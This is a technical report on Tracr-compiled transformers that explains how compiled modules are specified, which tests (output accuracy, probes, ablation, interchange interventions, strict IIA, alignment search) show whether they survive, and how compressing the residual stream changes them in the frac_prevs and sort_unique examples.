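# Whether the modules of compiled transformers survive compression and fine-tuning

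## Compiled transformers and the modules planted in them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. An optimizer ordinarily sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, by adjusting them over many training examples until the outputs are good. Nobody decides in advance which part of the network will do which job. For a compiled transformer, someone writes a short program and a compiler calculates weights that make the network carry it out, so the program's author knows which component performs each step.

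Compiled transformers are small and solve toy problems, such as sorting four numbers. They are useful mainly to interpretability researchers, who try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned and rarely have anything to check their answer against. With a compiled network, they know the algorithm in advance. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) rates benchmarks of this kind as the clearest established ground truth for methods that locate circuits, the sets of components that perform given tasks. More ambitiously, researchers who know what each component does might be able to prove something about the whole network from statements about its components. Both uses require the components to stay where the compiler put them, but people who work with compiled transformers often alter them by compressing them into fewer dimensions or training them further.

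### Residual stream, heads and MLP layers

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single letters or digits in the examples below. At each token position the network keeps a vector of fixed length, the residual stream, which starts as an embedding of the token and its position. Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers then alternate in updating it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel. Each layer reads the vector through one linear map and adds its result back through another, so at any depth the vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer writes into a set of directions stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

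The table $x$ holds all residual vectors, one row per position. An MLP layer processes each position separately by computing $\sigma(xW_1)W_2$, where $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. An attention layer moves information between positions. It has one or more heads that work independently, and their results are added together. Each head computes $A\,x\,W_{OV}$, where $A=\mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^\top)$. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. So $W_{QK}$ determines which positions each position reads from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what information the head reads there and the directions in which it writes the result.

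### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), a programming language that allows only operations that transformer layers can perform. Each RASP variable is a sequence with one value per input position. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on.

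Elementwise operations compute a new sequence position by position. On the input "hello", `3*indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. Each result depends only on its own position, so an MLP layer can compute it. Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions. `select` compares every position of one sequence with every position of another and returns a square table of true and false values. `aggregate` takes that table and a further sequence and, for each row, averages the sequence's values at the positions marked true. If a row marks the first two positions and the sequence is 10, 20, 30, the result for that row is 15. The table corresponds to the attention pattern $A$, and the averaging is what a head does with it. RASP also has `selector_width`, which counts the true values in each row. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, since a transformer has a fixed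 number of layers. *ALTA*, a later language and compiler in the same line, adds loops.

Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, but did not address the weights. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented a compiler that produces those weights.

### From program to weights

Tracr first turns the program into a graph, with one node per operation and an arrow wherever one operation uses the result of another. It then works out which values each result can take. This set is always finite because the vocabulary and input length are bounded, though Tracr's heuristics may include values that never occur. Next, it translates each node independently into an MLP or attention block from a library of hand-made designs, which is the most important step for anyone interested in modules. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each operation comes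 after those it depends on, gives every variable its own part of the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices without any training.

According to the documentation that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published with the code, the first node might write to the first five coordinates of the residual stream, the second to the next five, and so on. These ranges do not overlap, so the variables occupy orthogonal subspaces, and writing one does not change what is read from the others. Tracr reserves each range through all layers, including those where nothing uses the variable.

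Tracr can encode a variable in two ways. In a one-hot encoding, which Lindner and colleagues call categorical, each possible value has its own dimension, which is 1 when the variable has that value and 0 otherwise. In a numerical encoding, the variable has a single dimension, and its value is the magnitude along that dimension. One-hot is the default and generally uses more dimensions. The programmer can't always choose between them, because Tracr's heads can compare only one-hot variables, so the inputs to a `select` must be one-hot. Averaging over several positions requires a numerical encoding, since the average of several one-hot vectors is no longer one-hot.

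An MLP block with one-hot input and output is a lookup table. With numerical input and output, its first matrix sorts the input into buckets and its second gives each bucket an output value. Tracr has a list of the input values that can occur and places the buckets to keep the error on those values small. For an attention block, Tracr builds a score matrix with 1 for every pair the selector marks true and 0 for the rest, then multiplies it by 100. After the softmax, the selected positions share the attention almost equally and the others get almost none.

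A softmax cannot return a row of zeros, however, so a position that selects no tokens must still attend to something. Every input therefore starts with an extra beginning-of-sequence token, BOS. Its score before scaling is usually ½, which is higher than an unselected token's score and lower than a selected one's. These settings imply that BOS gets about $e^{-50}$, or 2 × 10⁻²², of the weight of a selected token (calculated here from the construction; Lindner and colleagues give no figure). That is far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so a freshly compiled head is exact for practical purposes.

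Tracr accepts slightly less than full RASP. Weiss and colleagues let the programmer combine selectors with "and" and "or", but a single attention head cannot do this in general. The programmer can work around this by first building variables that hold pairs of values. Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate that step, partly because it would break the one-to-one match between selectors in the program and heads in the network.

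### Counting: frac_prevs

The main example of Lindner and colleagues is a program of three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For each position it gives the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x". The comparison is `<=`, so the current token counts too.

The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions, and Lindner and colleagues can label each one. Twelve hold the input: five for the position, six for the token (a, b, c, x, BOS and a padding token), and one that holds the constant 1. The other two hold the numerical variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

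An example input is "xacx", preceded by BOS. The first attention layer does nothing; it exists only because the architecture starts with attention while the program starts with an elementwise operation. The first MLP layer reads the token dimensions and writes `is_x`, which is 1, 0, 0, 1 for the four letters. In the second attention layer, a single head averages `is_x` over each position and everything before it, and writes the result to `frac_prevs`. The head's attention scores depend only on the position dimensions. The first x attends only to itself and gets 1. The a has one x among two tokens, the c one among three, and the last x two among four, so the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The final MLP layer also does nothing.

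### Sorting: sort_unique

The program `sort_unique` puts numbers without repeats in order, and its steps lean on one another more heavily. For each token it counts the smaller tokens in the input. That count, `target_pos`, is the place where the token belongs, and a second round of `select` and `aggregate` moves the token there. In the input 3 5 4 2, one token is smaller than 3, three are smaller than 5, two are smaller than 4 and none is smaller than 2, which makes `target_pos` 1, 3, 2, 0. Output position 0 then looks for the token whose `target_pos` is 0 and finds the 2, position 1 finds the 3, and the result is 2 3 4 5. (The listing in the Tracr paper has `<=` where this account has "smaller", which would add one to every count. The program library from DeepMind uses the strict comparison.)

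Computing the count takes two components, because an attention head can average but not sum. In this construction, the head always attends to BOS as well as to all smaller tokens. It averages a 1 from BOS with a 0 from each smaller token, so with $w$ smaller tokens the result is $1/(1+w)$. For the input 3 5 4 2, the averages are 1/2, 1/4, 1/3 and 1. The first MLP layer converts each average $a$ back to a count, $w = 1/a - 1$, and writes it in one-hot form because the next head has to compare it with `indices`. Lindner and colleagues' labels for this network list 25 dimensions, six of them for `target_pos`. A numerical encoding would need only one dimension, and the network seems to switch to such an encoding under compression.

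A network can also sort without a variable like `target_pos`. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to sort. Those with the two layers their RASP program requires averaged 99.8 percent accuracy, and those with only one layer averaged 99.0 percent. Attention in the one-layer networks was fairly uniform, and Weiss and colleagues concluded that these networks had learned to count how often each symbol of the limited alphabet occurs and to read the sorted sequence off the counts. This result shows that the sorting task alone does not force a network to keep `target_pos`, but it doesn't show what training does to a compiled program, because these networks never contained one.

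### What makes a planted module

A planted module is an attention head or MLP layer that the compiler built for one step of the program, together with the variables it reads and writes. Its specification consists of the weights, the input variables and output variable (each with its encoding and its directions in the residual stream), and the function from inputs to output. Specifying a module means claiming that whenever the residual stream holds valid encodings of the inputs, the component adds the encoding of the function's value to the output directions and adds nothing elsewhere. The two example programs contain five modules in total.

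| Program | Component | Reads | Writes | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | MLP 1 | `tokens` (one-hot) | `is_x` (numerical) | 1 if the token is x, otherwise 0 |
| `frac_prevs` | head in attention 2 | `indices` (one-hot), `is_x` (numerical) | `frac_prevs` (numerical) | mean of `is_x` up to the current position |
| `sort_unique` | head in attention 1 | `tokens` (one-hot) | an intermediate value (numerical) | $1/(1+w)$ for $w$ smaller tokens |
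| `sort_unique` | MLP 1 | the intermediate value (numerical) | `target_pos` (one-hot) | $w$, recovered from $1/(1+w)$ |
| `sort_unique` | head in attention 2 | `target_pos`, `indices`, `tokens` (all one-hot) | `sort` (one-hot) | the token whose `target_pos` equals the current position |

Program steps do not always correspond one-to-one with network components. The single operation `selector_width` compiles to two modules. In larger programs, Tracr also merges MLP blocks that can run in parallel into one layer. For example, one Tracr program calls `frac_prevs` twice to compare the shares of opening and closing parentheses, and the compiled network computes both calls in the same layers. The module for each call is then a group of hidden units inside an MLP layer.

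The definition does not depend on particular coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. After such a rotation, `is_x` would no longer have a coordinate to itself, but it would still have a direction at right angles to those of all other variables, and the module would be intact.

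### Why prove things module by module

Toy programs don't need a proof by modules. `frac_prevs` with four letters and five positions has 4⁵ = 1,024 inputs of full length, and a computer can try them all. Exhaustive checking becomes impractical as vocabulary and length grow, and Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, note that verifying transformers in general is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Smaller pieces are easier to verify. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), software verifiers did best on single layers and activation functions, and their success rate fell below ten percent on whole networks. Knowing the mechanism also helps. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved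 lower bounds on the accuracy of small trained transformers and found that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of how the network works. For a compiled network, that understanding is available from the start. The plan is therefore to prove a short statement about each module and combine the statements into a proof about the whole network. The combined proof holds only as long as the modules communicate solely through the variables that the statements mention. Compression makes variables share dimensions, so writing one disturbs the reading of another. Training can change any weight, and an ordinary training loss rewards the right output however the network computes it. When Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, replaced the attention heads of a tiny model with symbolic programs and retrained it, the model recovered its task by bypassing the programs.

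### Why people change compiled networks anyway

Unmodified Tracr networks do not closely resemble trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) observe in *InterpBench* that most of the compiled networks' weights and activations are zero, that no variables share dimensions, and that the task uses only a small portion of the activations. They consider this a concrete threat to any evaluation that relies on such networks. A method that finds circuits by looking for the few nonzero weights would score perfectly on them and be useless elsewhere. Tracr also leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the whole residual vector before a layer reads it. With normalization, the magnitude that a layer reads for a numerical variable would depend on everything else in the residual stream. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) adds that Tracr assumes bias terms in the MLP layers and absolute position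 numbers, and that components common in current language models violate both assumptions.

Part of the gap is permanent. Lindner and colleagues do not expect anyone to compile a full language model, and they advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for an interpretability tool. RASP as it stands handles only all-or-nothing selection and definite outputs, while a language model shifts the probabilities of many possible next tokens. The zeros and the private dimensions are easier to remove, usually by compression and further training. For instance, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to generate 100 variants of each compiled network, with different architectures and weights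 and at least 96 percent accuracy. They then used the variants to test a measure of whether two networks run the same algorithm. The test is valid only if every variant still runs its original program.

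## Tests for whether a planted module is still there

When someone reports that a compiled network's modules survived compression or retraining, they may mean any of five things. The first is that the network still gives the program's output. The second is that the component the compiler built for a step still computes that step. The third is that the variable still lies along its original directions in its original form, one-hot or numerical. The fourth is that later layers still use the component's value, and changing that value alters the output as the program predicts. The fifth is that nothing except that component contributes to the step.

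Any of these can hold while another fails. Swapping the weights of two heads in the same layer moves each head's step to the other head but changes neither the output nor the encodings. Reversing the sign of the final readout in `frac_prevs` makes the output wrong but leaves both modules unchanged. When Lindner and colleagues compressed `sort_unique`, they froze the weights of every layer, so no step could move to a new component, but `target_pos` seems to have changed from a one-hot vector to a single number. A module can also lose its causal role without changing itself. The variable `is_x` carries the same information as the token dimension for x, so a retrained head could average the token dimension directly. MLP 1 would still compute `is_x` correctly in its original encoding, but no later component would use it.

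### Tests that only observe

Output accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network gives the program's answer. A perfect score over every possible input shows that the network behaves like the program, but a network that bypasses its modules can get that score too. High accuracy on a sample shows even less. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets. On strings of fewer than 28 brackets, every model picked the correct closing bracket at least 97 percent of the time. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, their accuracy was far from optimal, and Wen and colleagues took this to mean that the models had not found the correct parsing algorithm.

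Lindner and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output in the compiled network and the matching output in the compressed one, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. For `sort_unique`, the average stayed around 0.8 although accuracy was almost perfect, and the layer outputs showed that `target_pos` was responsible. Cosine similarity can therefore be used to detect a change that accuracy misses, but not to tell whether the change did any harm. A module with a new encoding may still do its job, and rotating the residual stream would also lower the score. The score can also stay fairly high after a serious loss. If four one-hot variables each contribute a single 1 to a vector and one of them vanishes, the cosine between the old and new vectors is still $\sqrt{3}/2$, or 0.87 (calculated here).

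Sun and Toneva avoid the problem with rotations by using a similarity measure that allows for a linear transformation between the two networks. They score, from 0 to 1, whether a network resembles variants of another network as closely as those variants resemble each other. Four of their six programs for recognizing permutations sort the numbers first, and two count them. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. It clearly separates broad approaches, but it applies to whole networks and cannot show which module changed.

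A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a variable from the network's activations. High accuracy shows that a linear map can extract the variable. For `is_x`, this is weak evidence that MLP 1 still works, because a probe would score 100 percent on the token embedding, before MLP 1 has run. Probe accuracy also doesn't show whether a variable is stored as a number or as a one-hot vector. If the network stores `target_pos` as a number $v$, the linear scores $kv - k^2/2$, for $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, are highest at $k = v$, so a linear classifier can read the number as accurately as the one-hot version (calculated here).

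In a compiled network, the compiler's labels give the original directions of every variable. Reading a component's output along those directions is a better test than training a probe. If this readout still gives the right values, the variable's location and encoding have both survived. If only a newly trained probe recovers the values, the variable is present in some other form.

### Attention maps and single weight matrices

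An attention map shows which positions a head reads from, and the compiler fixes the correct map for each head. A test can therefore compare a head's map with the correct one, but Wen and colleagues give good reasons not to rely on that comparison alone.

The natural way to match brackets is to keep a stack of the open ones, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that focus on the last unmatched open bracket. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the task without any such pattern. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer supplies a vector $e$ for each bracket that depends only on its type and depth. For perfect predictions at every length, the second layer essentially has to satisfy a balance condition:

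$$(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(e_1 - e_2) = 0$$

Here $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ belong to a matching pair, $e_1$ and $e_2$ belong to any two closing brackets that might attend to that pair, and $W_K^\top W_Q$ produces the attention scores. Under the equation, the difference in score between an open bracket and its partner is the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. The pair's contributions can then cancel everywhere, as they should, because a matched pair does not affect what comes next. Uniform attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight, satisfies the condition because all the scores are zero. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed in this way, and the models exceeded 99 percent accuracy.

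Ordinary training did not favor the stack pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained the same architecture from 40 random starting points and compared the attention maps on one test string. The squared difference between two maps averaged 2.20, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated maps. When they fixed the first layer's output to a simple code for type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so the variation depends heavily on how constrained the rest of the network is.

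A single weight matrix is no more reliable as evidence that a module is still there. Wen and colleagues take a sufficiently large transformer with random weights and choose any one of its matrices. They prove that, with high probability, setting some of the network's weights to zero can produce close approximations of two different transformers while leaving the chosen matrix identical in both. These models and constructions did not start from compiled programs, so the results do not show that a compiled head's attention drifts during retraining. They do show that an attention map contains no information about what the head copies or about the layers that use the result.

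### Ablation

None of these tests can show whether a component has a causal role, because none of them changes anything inside the network. In ablation, by contrast, the experimenter replaces a component's output with something uninformative, usually zeros or the component's average output, and checks whether the network's output changes. If it does, the component has some causal role.

The result can depend almost entirely on which values replace a component's own. Gupta and colleagues built a benchmark by training new networks to follow Tracr programs. In one of these networks, replacing the circuit components' values with those from another input changed the output in every case. Average values changed it in 22 percent of cases, and zeros in none. The design of compiled modules may explain such differences. Zero is a legitimate value for `is_x`, meaning "this is not an x". For a one-hot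 `target_pos`, however, a vector of zeros represents no position at all, and the average vector is a blend of every position. Both fall outside the range of inputs that the compiler built later layers to handle.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention uses only values that occur in actual runs. The experimenter runs the network on a source input $s$ and stores the value of one component, then runs it on a base input $b$ and replaces that component's value with the stored one. $\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ denotes the resulting output of model $M$, where $V$ is the replaced variable or component. The experimenter can do the same intervention on the program, which gives an exact prediction to check the network's output against.

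`sort_unique` can be tested with base input 3 5 4 2 and source input 2 3 4 5. The source is already in order, so its `target_pos` is 0, 1, 2, 3. When these values replace the base input's `target_pos`, the program leaves every token where it is and returns 3 5 4 2. A network that still outputs 2 3 4 5 is not using the `target_pos` that MLP 1 computed, however accurate the network is.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which network and program agree after the same replacement. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab presents the measure as a way to get beyond comparing inputs with outputs. For a program $P$, a network $M$, a program variable $V$, the component $\Pi(V)$ that should hold it, and a set $D$ of input pairs:

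$$\mathrm{IIA}(V) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, \Pi(V)) = \mathrm{IntInv}(P, b, s, V)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A score of 100 percent shows that the component keeps its causal role on the tested pairs. A module that now encodes its output differently can still pass, because the test replaces the component's whole output, including any new encoding.

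The score should be compared with the baseline that a network would reach by ignoring the module. In `frac_prevs`, suppose the four letters a, b, c and x are equally likely and the experimenter replaces `is_x` at one position. In 10 of the 16 combinations of base and source letter, `is_x` has the same value in both, so the replacement does not change the program's output. A network that ignores `is_x` would therefore score 62.5 percent (calculated here). To avoid this, the score should count only pairs for which the replacement changes the program's output. Each module should also have its own score, because an average over several can be high even when one of them has failed.

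Gupta and colleagues use a second quantity, node effect, which requires no prediction from the program. For a component $N$ and the correct output $y_b$ on the base input, its average is

$$\mathrm{effect}(N) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, N) \neq y_b\big]$$

Gupta and colleagues count a difference of 0.05 or more in a numerical output as a change. A high node effect shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on a well-known task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Replacing the output of the first MLP layer changed the answer 99.9 percent of the time, although the published circuit for the task does not include that layer.

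### Components that should not matter

IIA involves replacing only the components that the experimenter has matched to program variables, so it can miss the effects of other components. Gupta and colleagues show this with a three-node network for $3x + 2$ in which only one node belongs to the circuit. That node can pass every interchange intervention while the other two still affect the output.

The following formulas, worked out here, have this property. The matched node, $A$, computes $3x + 2$. Nodes $B$ and $C$ should be idle, but $B$ computes $x$ and $C$ computes $-x$. The output is $A + B + C$. The table uses $x = 1$ as the base input and $x = 4$ as the source.

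| Value taken from the source | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Output | Program's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| $A$ | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| $B$ | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| $C$ | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| $B$ and $C$ | 5 | 4 | −4 | 5 | 5 |

Replacing $A$ gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, because $B$ and $C$ both keep their base values and cancel. IIA and ordinary accuracy are both 100 percent. But replacing $B$ alone shifts the output by $s - b$, so its node effect is 1 for any two different inputs. $A$ has kept its causal role but does not exclusively control the output. A proof that the output is correct therefore needs both a correct statement about $A$ and the cancellation of $B$ and $C$, which any slight change to $B$ would break.

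Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strict version of the measure. Strict IIA is the share of cases in which the output stays correct after the experimenter replaces the value of a component that matches nothing in the program. It equals one minus the average node effect of those components. In their experiments, networks trained only to do well on the matched components often had other components with large effects. On the project's web page, Gupta and colleagues attribute this gap to the formal definition of a correct abstraction, which covers interventions on all components, including those that the ordinary measure never touches.

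The last row of the table shows that replacing all the idle components at once isn't enough. Replacing them one at a time can also miss a problem. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) suspected that two supposedly idle heads could each hold a copy of the answer. A later layer could then discard whichever copy looks wrong, so replacing either head alone would reveal nothing. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore replaced a random subset each time, including each idle component with probability one half. In the $3x + 2$ network, two of the four possible subsets expose the problem.

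Even strict IIA can't detect dependence on a component that writes the same vector on every input, because the value from the source equals the value it replaces. The benchmark network for `frac_prevs` may contain something close to this. No component outside its circuit changed the output in more than 9 percent of interchange interventions, but setting one of them to zero changed it in 43 percent of cases. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's circuits may not be entirely true, and add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A truly constant contribution doesn't harm a proof as long as someone notices it and includes it in the calculation.

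### Searching for a module that has moved

These interventions require the experimenter to know which component to replace. After heavy retraining, a variable may have moved or spread across a layer. A common way to find it is distributed alignment search, which trains an invertible map $\phi$ from a layer's activations to new coordinates. The experimenter applies $\phi$, swaps some of the coordinates between two inputs, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations. Training adjusts $\phi$ so that the network's outputs match the program's predictions as often as possible.

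If $\phi$ is flexible enough, this procedure can succeed with almost any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that when nothing restricts $\phi$, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that each possible output can be reached from some activation at each layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. If a hidden state identifies its input, an unrestricted map can in effect look up the input, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose a hidden state that leads to that answer, which puts the algorithm in the map rather than in the network.

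Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that cannot do the task, a case their theorem does not cover. They used the name-completion task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA was perfect at every model size even when the weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including earlier ones.

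The usual reply is to restrict $\phi$ to linear maps, in practice rotations and reflections, which makes the test largely informative again. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's accuracy during training. But Sutter and colleagues note that these maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn some of the task.

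The restriction assumes that networks store each variable in a linear subspace of the activations, which is plausible but has not been established in general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly. It does mention small recurrent networks that do, and a disputed case in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. If a retrained network stored `target_pos` non-linearly, a linear search would miss it and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the module was gone.

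Compiled transformers are easier to test than most networks because the compiler supplies the original map, so testers don't have to search for one and can't choose one that inflates the score. If the compression is a linear projection, the projection matrix shows where each original direction has gone. Only retraining makes a search necessary, and two checks make its results more trustworthy. One is to run the same search on a network with random weights and see how much lower the score is. The other is to test the map on data that was not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA of their non-linear map fell sharply.

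### An order for the tests

Output accuracy is a sensible first test, on every possible input if there are few enough. The same runs provide the activations for the original readouts and the cosine similarities, with almost no extra compute. They also provide attention maps, which are useful mainly for deciding where to look next. Interchange interventions on the planted modules follow, since they need additional runs for each module and each pair of inputs. The strict test takes longer because the number of subsets doubles with each idle component. Ten components have 1,024 subsets, so sampling is usually the only practical choice. A search with a linear map takes the most compute and is necessary only if a module has failed in its original place.

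For numerical outputs, the experimenter should set the tolerance before starting. Gupta and colleagues removed everything outside the circuit from their `frac_prevs` network and found that 28.9 percent of outputs were correct to within 0.1, but 84.1 percent were correct to within 0.25.

| Accuracy | Original readout | IIA of the module | Strict IIA | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | correct | high | high | The module survives in all five senses on the tested inputs. |
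| high | wrong | high | high | The module survives with a new encoding. |
| high | either | high | low | The module keeps its role, but other components also affect the output. |
| high | correct | at baseline | not needed | The module still computes its value, and the network bypasses it. |
| high | wrong | at baseline | not needed | The planted module no longer does the step. A linear search may show that the step has moved. |
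| low | correct | not informative | not informative | The module still computes its value, and the fault lies in a later step. |
| low | wrong | not informative | not informative | The module or one before it has failed. Feeding the module correct inputs shows which. |

If the network solves the task but only a non-linear map finds the variable, the tests do not show whether the module is still there. A bypassed module may also be easy to bring back into use. Researchers check this by pruning the network or fine-tuning it again on its original task.

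## Compressing a compiled transformer into a smaller residual stream

Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, so even toy programs need a wide residual stream, with 14 dimensions for `frac_prevs` and 25 for `sort_unique`. DeepMind's documentation describes the aim of compression as learning a smaller embedding that keeps the computation faithful to the original program. To do this, Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix between the modules and the stream, leaving the compiled weights of every head and MLP layer unchanged. This worked fairly well for `frac_prevs`. The compressed `sort_unique` also gave the right answers, but it no longer stored one of its variables the way the program specifies.

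### One matrix for the whole network

$D$ is the number of dimensions in the original residual stream, and $d$ is the number in the smaller one. The matrix $W$ has $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and vectors are rows, as in the formulas for attention and MLP layers. Row $w_j$ of $W$ is the direction in the smaller stream that represents original dimension $j$. When a module produces an output $o$ with $D$ entries, the network adds $oW$ to the stream. To compute a module's input, the network multiplies the stream by $W^\top$, which expands it to $D$ entries again. The embedding, every layer and the final readout use the same $W$.

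Let $x$ be the sum of everything that the embedding and the layers have produced so far at one position, in the original coordinates. The stream then holds $xW$, and the next module reads $xWW^\top$. Its entry for dimension $j$ is

$$(xWW^\top)_j = \|w_j\|^2\,x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_i$$

The first term is the variable itself, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum is interference from all the other dimensions. With no compression, $WW^\top$ would be the identity matrix and every module would read exact values. With $d < D$ it can't be, because its rank is at most $d$, so at least one dimension has to lose signal or pick up interference. The $D \times D$ table $WW^\top$ therefore shows everything that compression does to the connections between modules. (The Tracr paper labels this table $W^\top W$, but under its own definition of $W$ that product would have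 only $d$ rows and columns.)

Training adjusts $W$ to reduce the sum of two losses. For an input sequence $t$, these are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{loss}\big(f(t), \hat f_W(t)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \sum_{\text{layer } i} \big\|h_i(t) - \hat h_{W,i}(t)\big\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the output of the compiled network, $h_i$ is the output of its layer $i$, and hats mark the same quantities in the compressed network. The output loss is cross-entropy for programs that return a category, such as a token, and mean squared error for programs that return a number. The layer loss is meant to make the compressed network follow the original computation step by step. Lindner and colleagues weighted the two losses equally and found that other weightings gave similar results.

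Each training run lasted 300,000 steps with a batch size of 256 and took one to four hours on two CPU cores. The optimizer was AdamW, a standard choice, with a weight decay of 0.1. The learning rate fell linearly from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ over the first half of training. Compressing `frac_prevs` to six dimensions involves training only 14 × 6 = 84 parameters, and the 76.8 million training examples are enough to repeat each of its 1,024 full-length inputs 75,000 times (calculated here). Insufficient training is therefore unlikely to explain any remaining errors.

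Because the modules are frozen, each one still applies the same function to whatever $D$ numbers it receives. Compression can distort only the inputs a module receives and the version of its output that reaches later modules.

The result is still an ordinary transformer, since $W$ can be multiplied into the neighboring weights (worked out here):

$$W_{QK} \to W^\top W_{QK} W, \quad W_{OV} \to W^\top W_{OV} W, \quad W_1 \to W^\top W_1, \quad W_2 \to W_2 W$$

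The method compresses the residual stream, the channel between the modules, to width $d$. The new network has as many layers, heads and hidden MLP units as before, so the modules stay the same size.

### frac_prevs in six dimensions

Compression can shrink the residual stream of `frac_prevs` from 14 dimensions to about six, and the network will still do the task essentially as well as the original, but the loss rises with fewer dimensions than that.

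Lindner and colleagues looked at the overlaps in $WW^\top$ for an eight-dimensional version to see how the variables share the smaller space. The program needs the token dimension for x and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and these mostly have their own dimensions. The dimensions for a, b and c are gone, because the program only checks whether a token is an x.

The layer loss, which is meant to keep the compressed network close to the original, does not protect these letters. It compares only what the layers write, and the letter codes come from the embedding, so dropping them increases neither loss. Dropping them saves only three of the six dimensions that must be removed to go from 14 to eight. The other three must come from overlap, or from dropping further inputs such as the padding token.

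Much of the overlap is among the position codes, whose directions are not orthogonal. Lindner and colleagues connect this with earlier findings on superposition, in which a model stores more variables than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Superposition works best for variables that are rarely active together, and two position codes are never active together because a token has only one position. A small example, worked out for this report, shows why that helps. Three one-hot codes can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When the first code is active, a module reads 1, −½, −½ instead of 1, 0, 0. The correct entry is still clearly the largest, and the two inactive codes add no further error.

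The overlap between `is_x` and the token dimension for x has a different cause. Both are active on every x once MLP 1 has run, so the usual account of superposition fits them poorly. Lindner and colleagues attribute the overlap to the two carrying nearly the same information. This kind of sharing should be common in programs with several steps, because each step computes its variable from earlier ones.

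Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to reduce dimensions, keeps the directions along which the activations vary most, whether or not any later module reads them. If the four letters are equally likely, the dimension for a varies exactly as much as the one for x, so PCA does not favor x over a. Over inputs of four letters, the program's output, `frac_prevs`, varies only about half as much (calculated here) because it is an average, so PCA ranks it below the unused inputs. When Lindner and colleagues kept the first eight principal components, the result lacked the selectivity of the trained matrix, which retained what the task needs and discarded the rest.

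### sort_unique changes an encoding

Lindner and colleagues found that for some models the cosine similarity between compressed and original layer outputs stays well below 1 even as accuracy approaches 100 percent. The compressed `sort_unique` model, for example, has nearly perfect accuracy but a similarity of about 0.8 because of the `target_pos` variable.

In the compressed network, this variable uses a single dimension instead of one for each possible place, which suggests the network now encodes the place as a magnitude along that dimension.

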